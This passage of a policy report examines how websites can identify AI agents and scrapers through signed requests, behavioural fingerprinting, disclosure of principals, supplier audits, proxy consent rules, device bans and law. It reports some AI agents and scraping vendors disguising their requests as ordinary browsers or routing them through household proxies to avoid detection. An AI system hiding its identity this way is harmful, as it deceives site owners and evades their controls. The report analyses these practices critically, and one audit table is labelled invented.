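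A signature from Browserbase would have settled only part of the dispute between Cloudflare and Perplexity. It would have shown at once that the disguised visitor was a rented browser, but Cloudflare would still have needed Browserbase's records, or a separate key for each customer, to find out whether Perplexity had rented it.

The draft allows a request to carry more than one signature. In its example, Alice's agent signs a request and gives it to a hosted browser. The browser signs the version it sends, and its signature also covers the agent's. The website checks the two signatures separately. If both are valid, they prove that the browser forwarded a request Alice's agent had signed, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it, because the draft leaves delegation to a later document.

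Ruth's developer could use the same method with its scraping vendor by sending a signature with the page's address. The shop would then see both names. But if the signature covered only the domain, the vendor could misuse it to collect the shop's whole catalogue in the developer's name until the signature expired. Signing the exact page and setting a short expiry would prevent that, but the signature might expire while the job waits in the vendor's queue.

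When an agent uses a search-results API, there may be no live request to the shop to sign. Google's crawler could have signed its earlier visit, but that would identify Google, not the companies that later received the text. If the API company scrapes Google, any signature would go to Google rather than the shop, and a company that disguises its queries has good reason not to sign them. A signature on a live fetch also covers only that visit, not the answers later drawn from a stored copy.

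### Who signs as of late 2026

Several large companies have started signing their agents' requests, though often only for some products or some requests. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the security company DataDome noticed Meta's first signatures, which Meta had not announced. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) names four agents that do not sign their requests.

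| Agent or service | Signing |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | Signs its requests |
| Google-Agent | Signs some requests, as an experiment |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | Signs browser traffic with Amazon's key |
| Meta's Muse and Meta-WebIndexer | Have signed a small share of requests since about 12 October |
| OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Browser Use, Skyvern | Do not take part |

In the table, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, but its Atlas browser does not. This may be because ChatGPT agent runs on OpenAI's machines, while Atlas runs on the user's own computer, and a private key installed on millions of computers would not stay private for long. OpenAI's servers could sign for Atlas instead, but they would then have to take part in every visit. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, makes a similar distinction between cloud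 agents, some of which sign, and agents that work inside a customer's own browser, which may look exactly like the customer.

Cloudflare checks signatures across its network, and Vercel, Shopify and Stytch have added support for checking them. Google still advises websites to rely mainly on IP addresses and domain records and use signatures as a supplement. Rijo's list of signers does not include xAI's fetcher, which used browser names in both university tests.

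### Recognising an agent by what it does

In fingerprinting, a website records how a visitor connects and behaves, and software compares the record with those of known agents. This doesn't require the agent's cooperation.

*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong et al., 2026) tested this at the University of Massachusetts Amherst with three open-source agent frameworks (AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern) and three browser-operating agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each agent worked through the same seven pages 30 times. Thirty people also worked through the pages, and three conventional crawlers visited them 30 times each. The team trained a classifier on 29 runs of each kind, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until it had tested every run.

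| Information given to the classifier | Features | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 9 | 85.7% |
| Encryption and connection settings | 36 | 76.7% |
| Request headers, such as the User-Agent | 35 | 82.0% |
| Typing, clicking, scrolling and mouse movement | 108 | 100% |

Combining all four also gave 100%. The crawlers are missing from the behavioural test because they didn't run the script that recorded behaviour. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had almost identical connection settings and headers, and the classifier never identified a Gemini run correctly from either of these alone. It could tell the three apart by their behaviour on the pages.

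Some of that behaviour was specific to the test website. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last exercise in all 30 runs, and only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked a button that appeared when the pointer moved over a panel. The classifier could use these differences, but an ordinary shop's website has no such exercises. Kang and colleagues also had the participants use a researcher's laptop to protect their privacy, so the classifier may have been recognising the laptop when it identified people by their connection settings.

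The perfect score for people is also less certain than it sounds. Even for its own website, the study can't rule out a true error rate of 9.5%, because a classifier with that rate would still get 30 people in a row right about one time in twenty. At that rate, a shop with 10,000 human visitors would mistake about 950 of them for agents or crawlers.

In a larger experiment, Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, gave seven agents 1,000 trials each, divided among booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. They had 56 students do the same tasks. Behaviour again identified the visitors almost perfectly. People typed more slowly and less evenly than the agents, and moved the mouse continuously, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to where they clicked.

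The team then trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third. The F1 scores below fall with both missed cases and false alarms, and a score of 1 means there were none.

| Task left out of training | Behaviour only | Behaviour and browser details |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Flight booking | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Shopping | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The classifier was much less reliable on a task it had not seen when it used behaviour alone. Adding browser details, such as screen size and fonts, restored most of the accuracy, but this result is probably too optimistic. Agents that run on the user's computer mostly showed the details of the researchers' three test machines, which were the same in training and testing. In real use, these agents would show the details of each user's own computer.

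Neither study tested an agent that was missing from the training data. Both classifiers choose from a fixed list, so they would label a new agent as a known one or as a person. Updates to known agents cause the same difficulty, and ChatGPT agent's browser details changed while Wang and colleagues were still collecting data.

A request like Ruth's would be harder to classify than any of these tasks. The vendor's fetcher loads only one page, without typing or scrolling, so the shop could use only the connection settings, the headers and perhaps a little timing. After three requests, Kang and colleagues' combined classifier had an F1 score of just over 0.6. Even reaching that score requires the website to know that the three requests belong together, which is difficult if each comes through a different home connection.

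Neither team sent its agents through residential proxies. Connection settings and headers should mostly reach the website unchanged, because the proxy company forwards encrypted data without rewriting it. But relaying would change the timing, and nobody has measured how much accuracy would be lost.

A correct match would also identify only the software, not the customer using it. Anyone can download Browser Use or rent one of Browserbase's browsers, so if the shop's owner learned that Browser Use had sent the nine thousand requests, she still would not know whom to bill.

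### Privacy and the disclosure of principals

Signing takes away some anonymity, and Meunier and Major say their system is unsuitable for anyone who doesn't want to be identified. They advise operators to use a key for a company or a role, because a key for one person would let websites track that person. Under this advice, the shop might learn the name of Ruth's developer but nothing about Ruth.

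In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) propose that agents should identify both themselves and their principals, the people or organisations they act for. They argue that if a person is entitled to use a service, an agent acting for that person should normally be allowed to use it too. A website can't honour this right unless it can distinguish such an agent from a scraper that merely claims to have a user.

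But Ruth can read the shop's page without giving her name, and so can someone reading about an illness or a divorce. If their agents had to name them, they would lose that anonymity by delegating the task. Pattison and colleagues propose that on pages open to anonymous visitors, an agent should by default show that somebody has authorised it without revealing who. That seems right for ordinary reading, though the website then has to trust whoever confirms the authorisation. In Ruth's case, this would have to be the developer, because the vendor doesn't know she exists.

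Cloudflare's recent work points to a compromise. Its *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes how intermediaries keep servers from seeing the user behind an agent. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that websites can now use a Hashed User ID, a scrambled code, to act on a single account behind an agent that many people share. The Norwich shop could block one abusive account without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent. Users would have less privacy if their code were the same everywhere, because websites could use it to combine their records.

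Pattison and colleagues mostly consider a user, an agent and a platform. Ruth's request passes through more parties, and each company has a different principal. The developer acts for Ruth, the vendor for the developer, and the proxy company for the vendor. If the vendor truthfully named its principal, the shop would learn only the developer's name. A useful disclosure rule would have to specify how many of these principals must be named.

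Fingerprinting also reduces privacy, because a website has to record everyone's behaviour to find the agents. Kang and colleagues cite research by Crichton and colleagues on 150,000 people, which found that users lose 78% to 85% of their anonymity within the first 60 seconds of a browsing session. A website that relies on signatures doesn't need to collect this information from human visitors.

### Who decides which signatures count

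Any website can check a signature without joining a scheme or asking permission. In practice, a company that handles traffic between the website and its visitors usually checks it. Cloudflare, one such company, requires signers to register before it counts their traffic as verified, so a small developer could follow the draft exactly and still be unverified on every website that leaves the decision to Cloudflare.

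Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in the outcome. On 1 July 2025, it added signatures to its programme for verified bots and began testing a service that charges crawlers for access. Rijo notes that you can't charge a crawler until you know whose it is. Pattison and colleagues worry more broadly that existing law and terms of service let platforms and security companies block agents almost at will, often without telling the user.

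Cloudflare's defenders could reply that somebody has to examine signers, because a valid signature from an unknown domain proves little, and that a small shop can't do this alone. I expect most shops would want the help. The objection is therefore stronger against the power to refuse signers than against registration itself.

Pattison and colleagues would limit that power by requiring platforms to disclose how they treat agents. Platforms could restrict agents only in response to concrete risks, such as overloaded servers or fraud, and would have to use the least restrictive means that works. They could not restrict agents to protect their own from competition. Researchers could test for unequal treatment by sending identical signed requests from a new domain before and after registering it with Cloudflare.

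Registration also doesn't show a website what a visitor intends to do. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, objects that an identity system shows who a visitor is but not whether to let it in. The draft *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) offers a partial answer with its "Signature Agent Card", on which a signer can state its purpose and how many requests it expects to send. The signer writes the card itself, so the stated purpose could be false, but the website could at least compare the expected number of requests with its log.

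### Why an operator might not sign

A signature makes an agent easier to block. Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots and sent their seven agents to the website. Only Manus failed to complete the tasks, and the team thinks this was because it identifies itself. Cloudflare's paid service might have blocked more of the agents.

Signing is useful when a website gives identified agents something it withholds from unidentified ones. Visa and Mastercard have built payment systems for agents on the same foundation as Web Bot Auth, and a shop that wants to sell a pump has good reason to admit a customer's agent. Signing also protects a company from blame for what impostors do. A vendor that collects prices for the shop's competitor benefits much less, because the shop would probably refuse it even if it identified itself.

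Websites can't keep out undeclared scrapers by refusing every unsigned request, because people's browsers don't sign their requests either. Meunier and Major stress that a missing signature isn't evidence that a visitor is automated or has something to hide. As long as shops admit unsigned visitors from household addresses and turn away declared scrapers, a scraping vendor that wants their pages has a reason to keep buying residential proxies.

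For agents that never identify themselves, Loosemore recommends limiting what any visitor can do, through measures such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer before an unusual step, and a way to undo it. These measures would protect Ruth if her agent ordered forty pumps by mistake, but they would do little about nine thousand requests to read a page.

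## What buyers, vendors, platforms and governments can require

The developer of Ruth's agent pays the scraping vendor, so it can make demands of the vendor that the Norwich shop cannot. The vendor pays the proxy company, which decides how to recruit homes into its network. Television makers, police and legislators also have some power over these companies.

| Remedy | Who acts | Question it could help answer |
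|---|---|---|
| Supplier records, audits and public lists | AI developers | Who asked, who carried it, and whether the carrier consented |
| Identity checks and limits on use | Proxy companies | Who asked |
| Consent standards | Proxy companies and app makers | Whether the carrier consented |
| Bans on proxy apps | Television makers and app stores | None, but they reduce the number of carriers |
| Seizures | Police, courts and technology companies | Who carried it, if investigators obtain the records |
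| Legal duties | Legislators and regulators | Who can be made to answer |

### What AI developers disclose about their suppliers

AI developers publish more about their own fetchers than about the outside companies they hire. OpenAI, for example, names three fetchers. Seiden and colleagues warn that such self-reports may be incomplete, outdated or wrong, and that some companies publish nothing about their scrapers. No major developer is known to publish a full list of the search-results APIs, scraping vendors, hosted browsers and proxy companies it uses.

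The closest existing disclosure is a developer's list of subprocessors, the outside companies that handle customers' personal data on its behalf. Anthropic's use of Brave became public in March 2025 because Brave Search appeared on its list. But Ruth's scraping vendor receives only the web address of a shop's page, so her developer could reasonably leave it off. Perplexity's use of Browserbase became public only in its dispute with Cloudflare, and nobody outside xAI has established who supplied the 7,774 IP addresses its fetcher used.

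A public list of web-access suppliers would cost little to produce. The shop's owner could use it to find and write to the companies that might have sent a request for a given developer, though she still couldn't tell which one had sent it. Developers may object that the list would help competitors copy their search systems and help websites block their suppliers. The objection about blocking is weak for residential proxies, where it matters most, because knowing which proxy company a developer uses doesn't help a shop recognise Colin's television. The objection about competitors is more reasonable, but subprocessor lists already reveal some of a developer's suppliers.

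### What a developer could put in the contract

A list of direct suppliers doesn't show where those suppliers get their connections. Layer3 Intel saw 28 proxy services using the White House network, but on most days it observed only one to three distinct exits there, so the services had very few devices to share. Resale would explain the overlap, as would several companies' software running on one device. A developer that investigated one of the 28 sellers would have learned little about who ran the device.

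An AI developer could require its scraping vendor to record the source of every household connection, allow audits, and get permission before using connections from another company. The vendor would need the same terms from its proxy company, or they would bind only the vendor.

Massive's *Best Practices for Consent-Based Residential Network Services* (2026) proposes making customers liable for the conduct of anyone they resell access to, "so accountability survives resale". Massive is a proxy company, and Spur found its SDK in television apps. It adopted the recommendations on 16 July and addressed them to policymakers and standards bodies. The liability proposal would help a website's owner find out who asked for a page. But the recommendations don't require a proxy company to tell its customers when it buys exit nodes from a competitor, which Ruth's developer needs to know.

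A small developer may have no power to negotiate such terms. Large developers probably do, since proxy vendors want their business. The Next Web's *Ethical proxy sourcing challenges*, an article based on a market report by the research site Proxyway, credits AI demand with helping Bright Data reach $300 million in annualised revenue, growing 50% a year. If a few large buyers insisted on these terms, smaller ones could choose vendors that had already accepted them.

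### An audit of 1,000 requests

Suppose the vendor has told Ruth's developer that it uses home internet connections only with the owners' consent, and that one named proxy company supplies all of them. To check, the developer registers a domain, puts up a plain product page, and sends the vendor 1,000 jobs to fetch it, mixed in with its ordinary ones. As in the KAUST tests, each job's web address ends in a different tag.

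For 500 of the tags, the server refuses visits from known data-centre networks. Otherwise, the vendor might never need to use a home internet connection, and the audit would miss the part of the service that most needs checking.

The results below are invented. The developer records which address finally fetched each page and looks up its network.

| Network | Requests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 480 | Pass, because no household appears to be involved |
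| Home or mobile provider | 460 | Needs a consent record |
| Unclear | 60 | Unknown |

The middle row is provisional because telecom companies rent out servers and some addresses have a misleading history. MaxMind's *Residential proxy detection* cites research by Doug Madory of the network-analysis company Kentik, who found proxy providers buying addresses from cash-strapped countries at war and moving them into American residential networks. An address that recently served households in Ukraine could then look like a home in Ohio. Some of the 460 requests may have come from machines that were not in a household.

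The developer picks 100 of the 460 at random and sends the vendor each address and the exact time. It asks which company supplied the exit node, which app enrolled it, what the consent screen said, and when the device's owner accepted. The developer shouldn't receive the owner's name, because a random device code is enough to connect the records.

| What the records show | Requests | Result |
|---|---|---|
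| Someone accepted a clear screen before the request was sent | 72 | Pass on paper |
| The owner accepted a free VPN's terms but saw no separate screen | 9 | Fail |
| The proxy company bought the connection from another seller, which refuses to share its records | 13 | Consent unknown, resale ban broken |
| Someone accepted a clear screen, but a security company saw the address in a botnet that day | 6 | Unknown |

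The six in the last row could have an innocent explanation, since households share IP addresses and internet providers reassign them. It is also possible that a criminal accepted the consent screen in the owner's place. The proxy company would have to examine the device's own records to find out.

Between 9 and 28 of the 100 requests lacked valid consent, depending on the unknown cases. That would be about 41 to 129 of all 460 requests. Allowing for sampling error, the true share in the vendor's household traffic could be roughly 5% to 37%. Even with that uncertainty, the developer should stop buying household connections from this vendor until the vendor drops the VPN's users and the undisclosed seller. The developer could keep using the vendor's data-centre service in the meantime.

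A perfect score could also be due to chance. If 3% of the household requests lacked consent, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about one time in twenty. For a vendor that sends a million requests a day through homes, 3% is 30,000 requests a day.

Even the 72 records that passed prove only that somebody pressed a button. The developer could test the records by installing one of the named apps on its own device and comparing the screen it sees with the one on file. Silent Push used a similar method to connect Peer2Profit with Astroproxy.

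The vendor might try to recognise the test page and send those jobs through its best-documented homes. Using several ordinary-looking domains and repeating the audit without notice would make this harder. If each page were 100 kilobytes, the traffic for all 1,000 pages would total 0.1 gigabytes and cost 80 cents at Bright Data's highest list price. Most of the expense would be the time spent checking records.

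Companies also have to keep those records. Massive recommends deleting participants' data on a short schedule and calls 60 days achievable. This protects households, but the recommendations don't separately require companies to keep proof of consent. A company that followed them could have nothing to show an auditor who asked in the third month. A better rule would require companies to keep the consent record, filed under a device code, for as long as the device is enrolled and for a fixed period afterwards, while still letting them delete the rest on schedule.

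### Who may buy access, and for what

A proxy company can identify a customer only if it has asked for identification. Bitsight reports that many services ask for none, accept untraceable cryptocurrency, and typically charge around $3 per gigabyte. Massive would require proxy companies to verify a customer's identity, intended use and payment, and to check sanctions lists, before giving full access. Resellers would face additional review.

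Oxylabs says on its sales page that choosing exit nodes by operating system or type of IP address "may require a quick KYC verification" (KYC means "know your customer"). This suggests that some customers can start with ordinary access before passing that check, although Spur has credited Oxylabs with holding video calls with customers. A buyer told that a company "vets its customers" should ask which customers it vets and when.

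The near absence of phishing-like connections through Bright Data's VPN in the Dutch test gives vetting some support, though only from one machine.

Limits on use are easier to test. Massive and The Next Web recommend restricting customers to the ports that web pages use, which would have stopped the spam that passed through the exit nodes of Huang and colleagues. The Next Web adds that reputable companies block risky destinations such as banks and login pages. Login pages can be hard to block because encryption hides a page's full address. A proxy company can block a login system that has its own domain name, but not a login page that shares a domain with the rest of a shop.

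Rate limits on each device or customer might not have protected the Norwich shop. Nine thousand requests in ten minutes is only 15 a second, and nearly every home sent just one. A limit on each device would never have been reached, and a limit on each customer would have to be very low to help. The shop needed a limit on the total traffic to any one website. Massive recommends watching for bursts of errors at a single target, and The Next Web says the most proactive companies monitor the health of the websites their customers visit. A scraper could still divide the job among several proxy companies so that none would see all the traffic.

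Criminals whom one proxy company rejects can buy from an anonymous seller. But a scraping vendor with well-known customers has more to lose by doing the same, so strict customer checks could at least separate commercial scraping from the worst abuse. The checks would also leave a record for anyone later entitled to see it.

### What would count as informed consent

Massive recommends that a company enrol a device only after its owner makes an "informed, affirmative, reversible decision". Colin would then see a screen with equally prominent accept and decline buttons. It would tell him that other people's traffic would leave through his connection and use his bandwidth, processor and electricity. He could withdraw with one click, and the company would have to ask again if the arrangement changed materially. The game's maker could not alter the screen, and would have to name the proxy company.

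These rules are stricter than a clause in a VPN's terms, but they don't require the company to tell Colin how much data it will relay, what kinds of customers will use his connection, or whether relaying continues after he closes the game. They also include no way to check that the person holding the remote owns the television or is an adult. Spur's Trevor Sutter, quoted by KrebsOnSecurity, argues that a single prompt in a television app can't replace continuing control and oversight by the platform.

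Massive has an interest in how anyone tests such a standard. It wants to bar companies that sell competing detection services from judging an operator, and to prevent any adverse listing based on a disputed result until the operator has exhausted its appeals. These rules would have restricted Spur, which less than four weeks earlier had reported finding no list of blocked home-network addresses in samples of Massive's software. A right to reply is fair because a false accusation could ruin a business. But if the accusation were true, a long appeal would leave households exposed, so a certifier should be able to publish a disputed finding alongside the company's answer.

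One of Massive's principles deserves wider use: testers should judge a safeguard by whether the prohibited outcome can happen, not by how the company tries to prevent it. To test consent this way, they would ask people who had just clicked "accept" to explain what they had agreed to. If most couldn't explain that strangers would use their connection, the consent screen would fail, however large its buttons were. Companies could fairly point out that few terms of service would pass this test, but most don't allow strangers to send requests that investigators may trace to the user's home.

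Oxylabs says several auditors and compliance organisations have certified its procedures. It also claims to use only consenting, informed users, which is hard to reconcile with its subsidiary's SDK being on infected television boxes. A certificate would be more convincing if the auditors had picked live exit nodes at random and published how many had a valid consent record. The same applies to PwC's audits of Bright Data.

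### Television makers' bans on proxy apps

LG's US subsidiary told KrebsOnSecurity in July 2026 that it was working with developers to remove proxy functions from its television apps and would suspend apps that kept them. Samsung followed on 3 August. According to PPC Land's *Samsung bans proxy SDKs*, the company had already restricted new apps with such functions, was adding a ban to its developer rules, and was working to remove existing apps. Samsung did not say when it would finish removing them.

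A ban should make it harder for proxy companies to recruit more people like Colin, though it doesn't help anyone trace a request. Nobody can yet say how much harder recruitment will be, and neither manufacturer has published how many households had accepted the prompts. Repeating Spur's scan would show whether the SDKs have disappeared from the stores, but not whether they have disappeared from people's homes. Samsung's statement covers apps "currently available in our store", and removing an app from a store doesn't necessarily delete it from a television, so Colin's puzzle game might keep relaying traffic.

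Older bans suggest that written rules also need enforcement. VPNCentral's *Over a Third of LG and Samsung Smart TV Apps* reports that Amazon prohibits apps that provide proxy services to third parties and that Roku bars Bright Data's SDK. It adds that some affected apps disappeared from Roku's store after The Verge, a technology news site, contacted the company.

Because publishers can change many of these apps after approval, a manufacturer could instead check what a television connects to. In the study by van Rijswijk-Deij, researchers reverse-engineered the exit software of 17 proxy providers, imitated it to find the servers it contacts, and identified 3,900 server addresses over eight months. Network operators can compare this list with their connection records to find exit nodes without reading any content. The list needs constant updating, which is harder for the five providers that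 assign servers only to authenticated software. An internet provider could use the same method to tell Colin which proxy company his television was contacting, which would be far more useful than a general warning about abuse.

Some owners would rather share their connection than watch adverts, and a total ban removes that choice. Both manufacturers also have a financial interest in the bans, because they sell advertising on their televisions, as PPC Land points out, and proxy SDKs let app makers earn money without adverts. The bans may still be justified, since several people share a television and most would never see the consent screen. A less restrictive rule could allow relaying only after the account holder entered a password, and require a monthly report of the data relayed and its destinations. This would preserve the choice, but the stores would have to supervise the proxy companies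 indefinitely, and a ban is simpler to enforce.

### Where customers go after a seizure

Google's action against IPIDEA in January 2026 seems to have helped a competitor, NetNut. Benjamin Brundage of Synthient told Krebs on Security that NetNut "gained significant popularity" afterwards and had come to match IPIDEA in daily traffic, size, quality and price. Within six months, the FBI acted against NetNut as well. IPIDEA had meanwhile been rebuilding by reselling other companies' services. QuoIntelligence warns that removing one provider may leave the underlying capacity in place.

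This is good evidence that some customers moved, but NetNut could have grown even if half of IPIDEA's customers had given up on proxies. To measure the effect, researchers would need to count devices or traffic across many networks before and after a seizure. Prices are a rougher test, because a large loss of supply should push them up. An August survey of ten providers, a month after the NetNut seizure, still found access for as little as $0.49 per gigabyte, so cheap supply had survived both operations. Without an earlier survey of the same providers, though, nobody can tell whether prices had risen.

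Criminals can also recruit new devices. The Next Web reports that Dutch authorities disrupted a botnet called ASOCKS with more than 17 million devices and a proxy shop under the same name. GreyNoise's *skynox7* describes a smaller campaign that turned 143 hijacked devices in 34 countries into proxies. Bans by television makers wouldn't stop either method of recruitment.

Google Threat Intelligence Group concludes that it must target the infrastructure of several connected providers. If competitors lost their devices at the same time, they would have fewer places to buy replacements. Such operations would need more preparation and probably the help of courts in more countries. Meanwhile, seizures that target one provider still impose financial costs, as the collapse in the share price of NetNut's parent shows, and may give investigators access to customer records.

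A developer should repeat its audit of a scraping vendor whenever police or Google disrupt a major residential proxy network, because the disruption can change which homes the vendor's traffic passes through. A vendor that passed an audit in June could have been using different homes by the end of July.

### Existing duties when one company collects and another uses

Consumer protection law could apply to the wording on Colin's screen. American states have already used it against television makers over automatic content recognition, which identifies what people are watching. Texas sued Hisense in December 2025 in a case concerning about 1.27 million residents, alleging that the company called the feature an "Enhanced Viewing Service" and explained it only after more than twenty clicks, PPC Land reports. Samsung ended a similar Texas lawsuit in February 2026 by agreeing to collect viewing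 data only with informed consent and to add clear and conspicuous screens, according to Bloomberg Government's *Samsung Updates Privacy Notice to End Paxton TV Spying Lawsuit* (2026).

The Samsung case ended in an agreement, so it doesn't bind other courts, and neither case concerned proxies. But the same complaint easily applies to proxies, because telling viewers that a company will "occasionally" use their connection can mislead them just as giving tracking a pleasant name can. Colin lives in Wales, where the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 prohibits traders from leaving out information that people need to make a decision. A regulator would be a better claimant than Colin, because his loss is probably a few pounds at most.

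Privacy law already requires similar checks on suppliers. Under Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that decides why and how to use personal data must choose contractors that offer sufficient guarantees of compliance. Those contractors must get the company's permission before bringing in subcontractors, and must submit to audits. These duties probably apply if Ruth's developer orders pages that contain personal data and the vendor acts only on the developer's instructions.

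The vendor's role depends on what it does with the pages. If it builds its own dataset and sells copies, it makes its own decisions about the data and has to justify them itself. The developer is then responsible for how it uses the data it buys, but loses the strict control over contractors that Article 28 provides. The proxy company can argue that it only forwards encrypted traffic, but its case is weaker for Colin's own data, because it chose to collect his address and the status of his television.

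The July 2026 guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, reject the common excuse that people consent to scraping by posting on an open page, according to PPC Land. The board also considers consent unlikely to work as a legal basis for large-scale scraping to train generative AI. Developers must therefore rely on another basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on the people concerned. Using residential proxies to hide the scraping would make that balance harder to defend, because those people could hardly expect the collection or object to it.

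The EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers that sign its copyright chapter promise to obey robots.txt and not to circumvent effective technical barriers when they collect training data with web crawlers. The promise also covers crawlers that others run on their behalf, so a signatory can't escape it by hiring a scraping vendor. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

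The code is voluntary, and these promises cover only training. They don't apply to a page that an agent fetches to answer Ruth's question unless the developer later trains on the copy. The developer also doesn't have to publish the names of the proxy companies its vendors use. In the United States, the ruling that let Reddit sue Perplexity as a possible circumventor may make buyers more careful about live requests too, but the ruling is preliminary.

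### Proposals that are not yet law

A bill in the US Congress would address disguised requests more directly. MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots* (2026) reports that the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, introduced on 24 July, would require AI-powered crawlers to disclose their identity and purpose to websites. Stan's *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $53,000 per violation and describes a campaign by 300 publishers to get the bill passed.

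If each of the nine thousand requests to the Norwich shop counted as a violation, the fines could reach $477 million. A penalty that large would be a serious threat to a company with assets in the United States, but someone would first have to find out who sent the requests. To close the gap in Ruth's case, the duty would have to cover both the vendor that sends disguised requests and the developer that orders them. Signed requests would give honest companies a practical way to comply.

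IST has concentrated on how proxy networks obtain home internet connections. After meeting internet providers, security researchers and law enforcement officials in early 2026, it published questions for policymakers. It asked what help app stores need to identify proxy SDKs, and whether Europe's Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms may treat other businesses, makes it easier or harder for them to act. It also asked which business relationships were driving the trade's growth, and which legal powers already allow governments to disrupt a network.

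LG and Samsung partly answered the question about app stores a few months later without waiting for a new law. Retailers have received less attention, although IST notes that major ones sell devices programmed to join proxy networks as soon as the buyer plugs them in. A buyer like Megan can usually find the shop more easily than the factory or the proxy company. Lawmakers could require shops to withdraw a model and refund its buyers once investigators show that it is infected.

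Shops would reasonably object that they can't take apart every box they sell, and that some of the infected XCPE boxes had Google's certification. The duty could therefore begin when a shop receives a warning about a particular model. Brundage has already published some of the necessary information in a list of the television boxes most common in the Kimwolf botnet.
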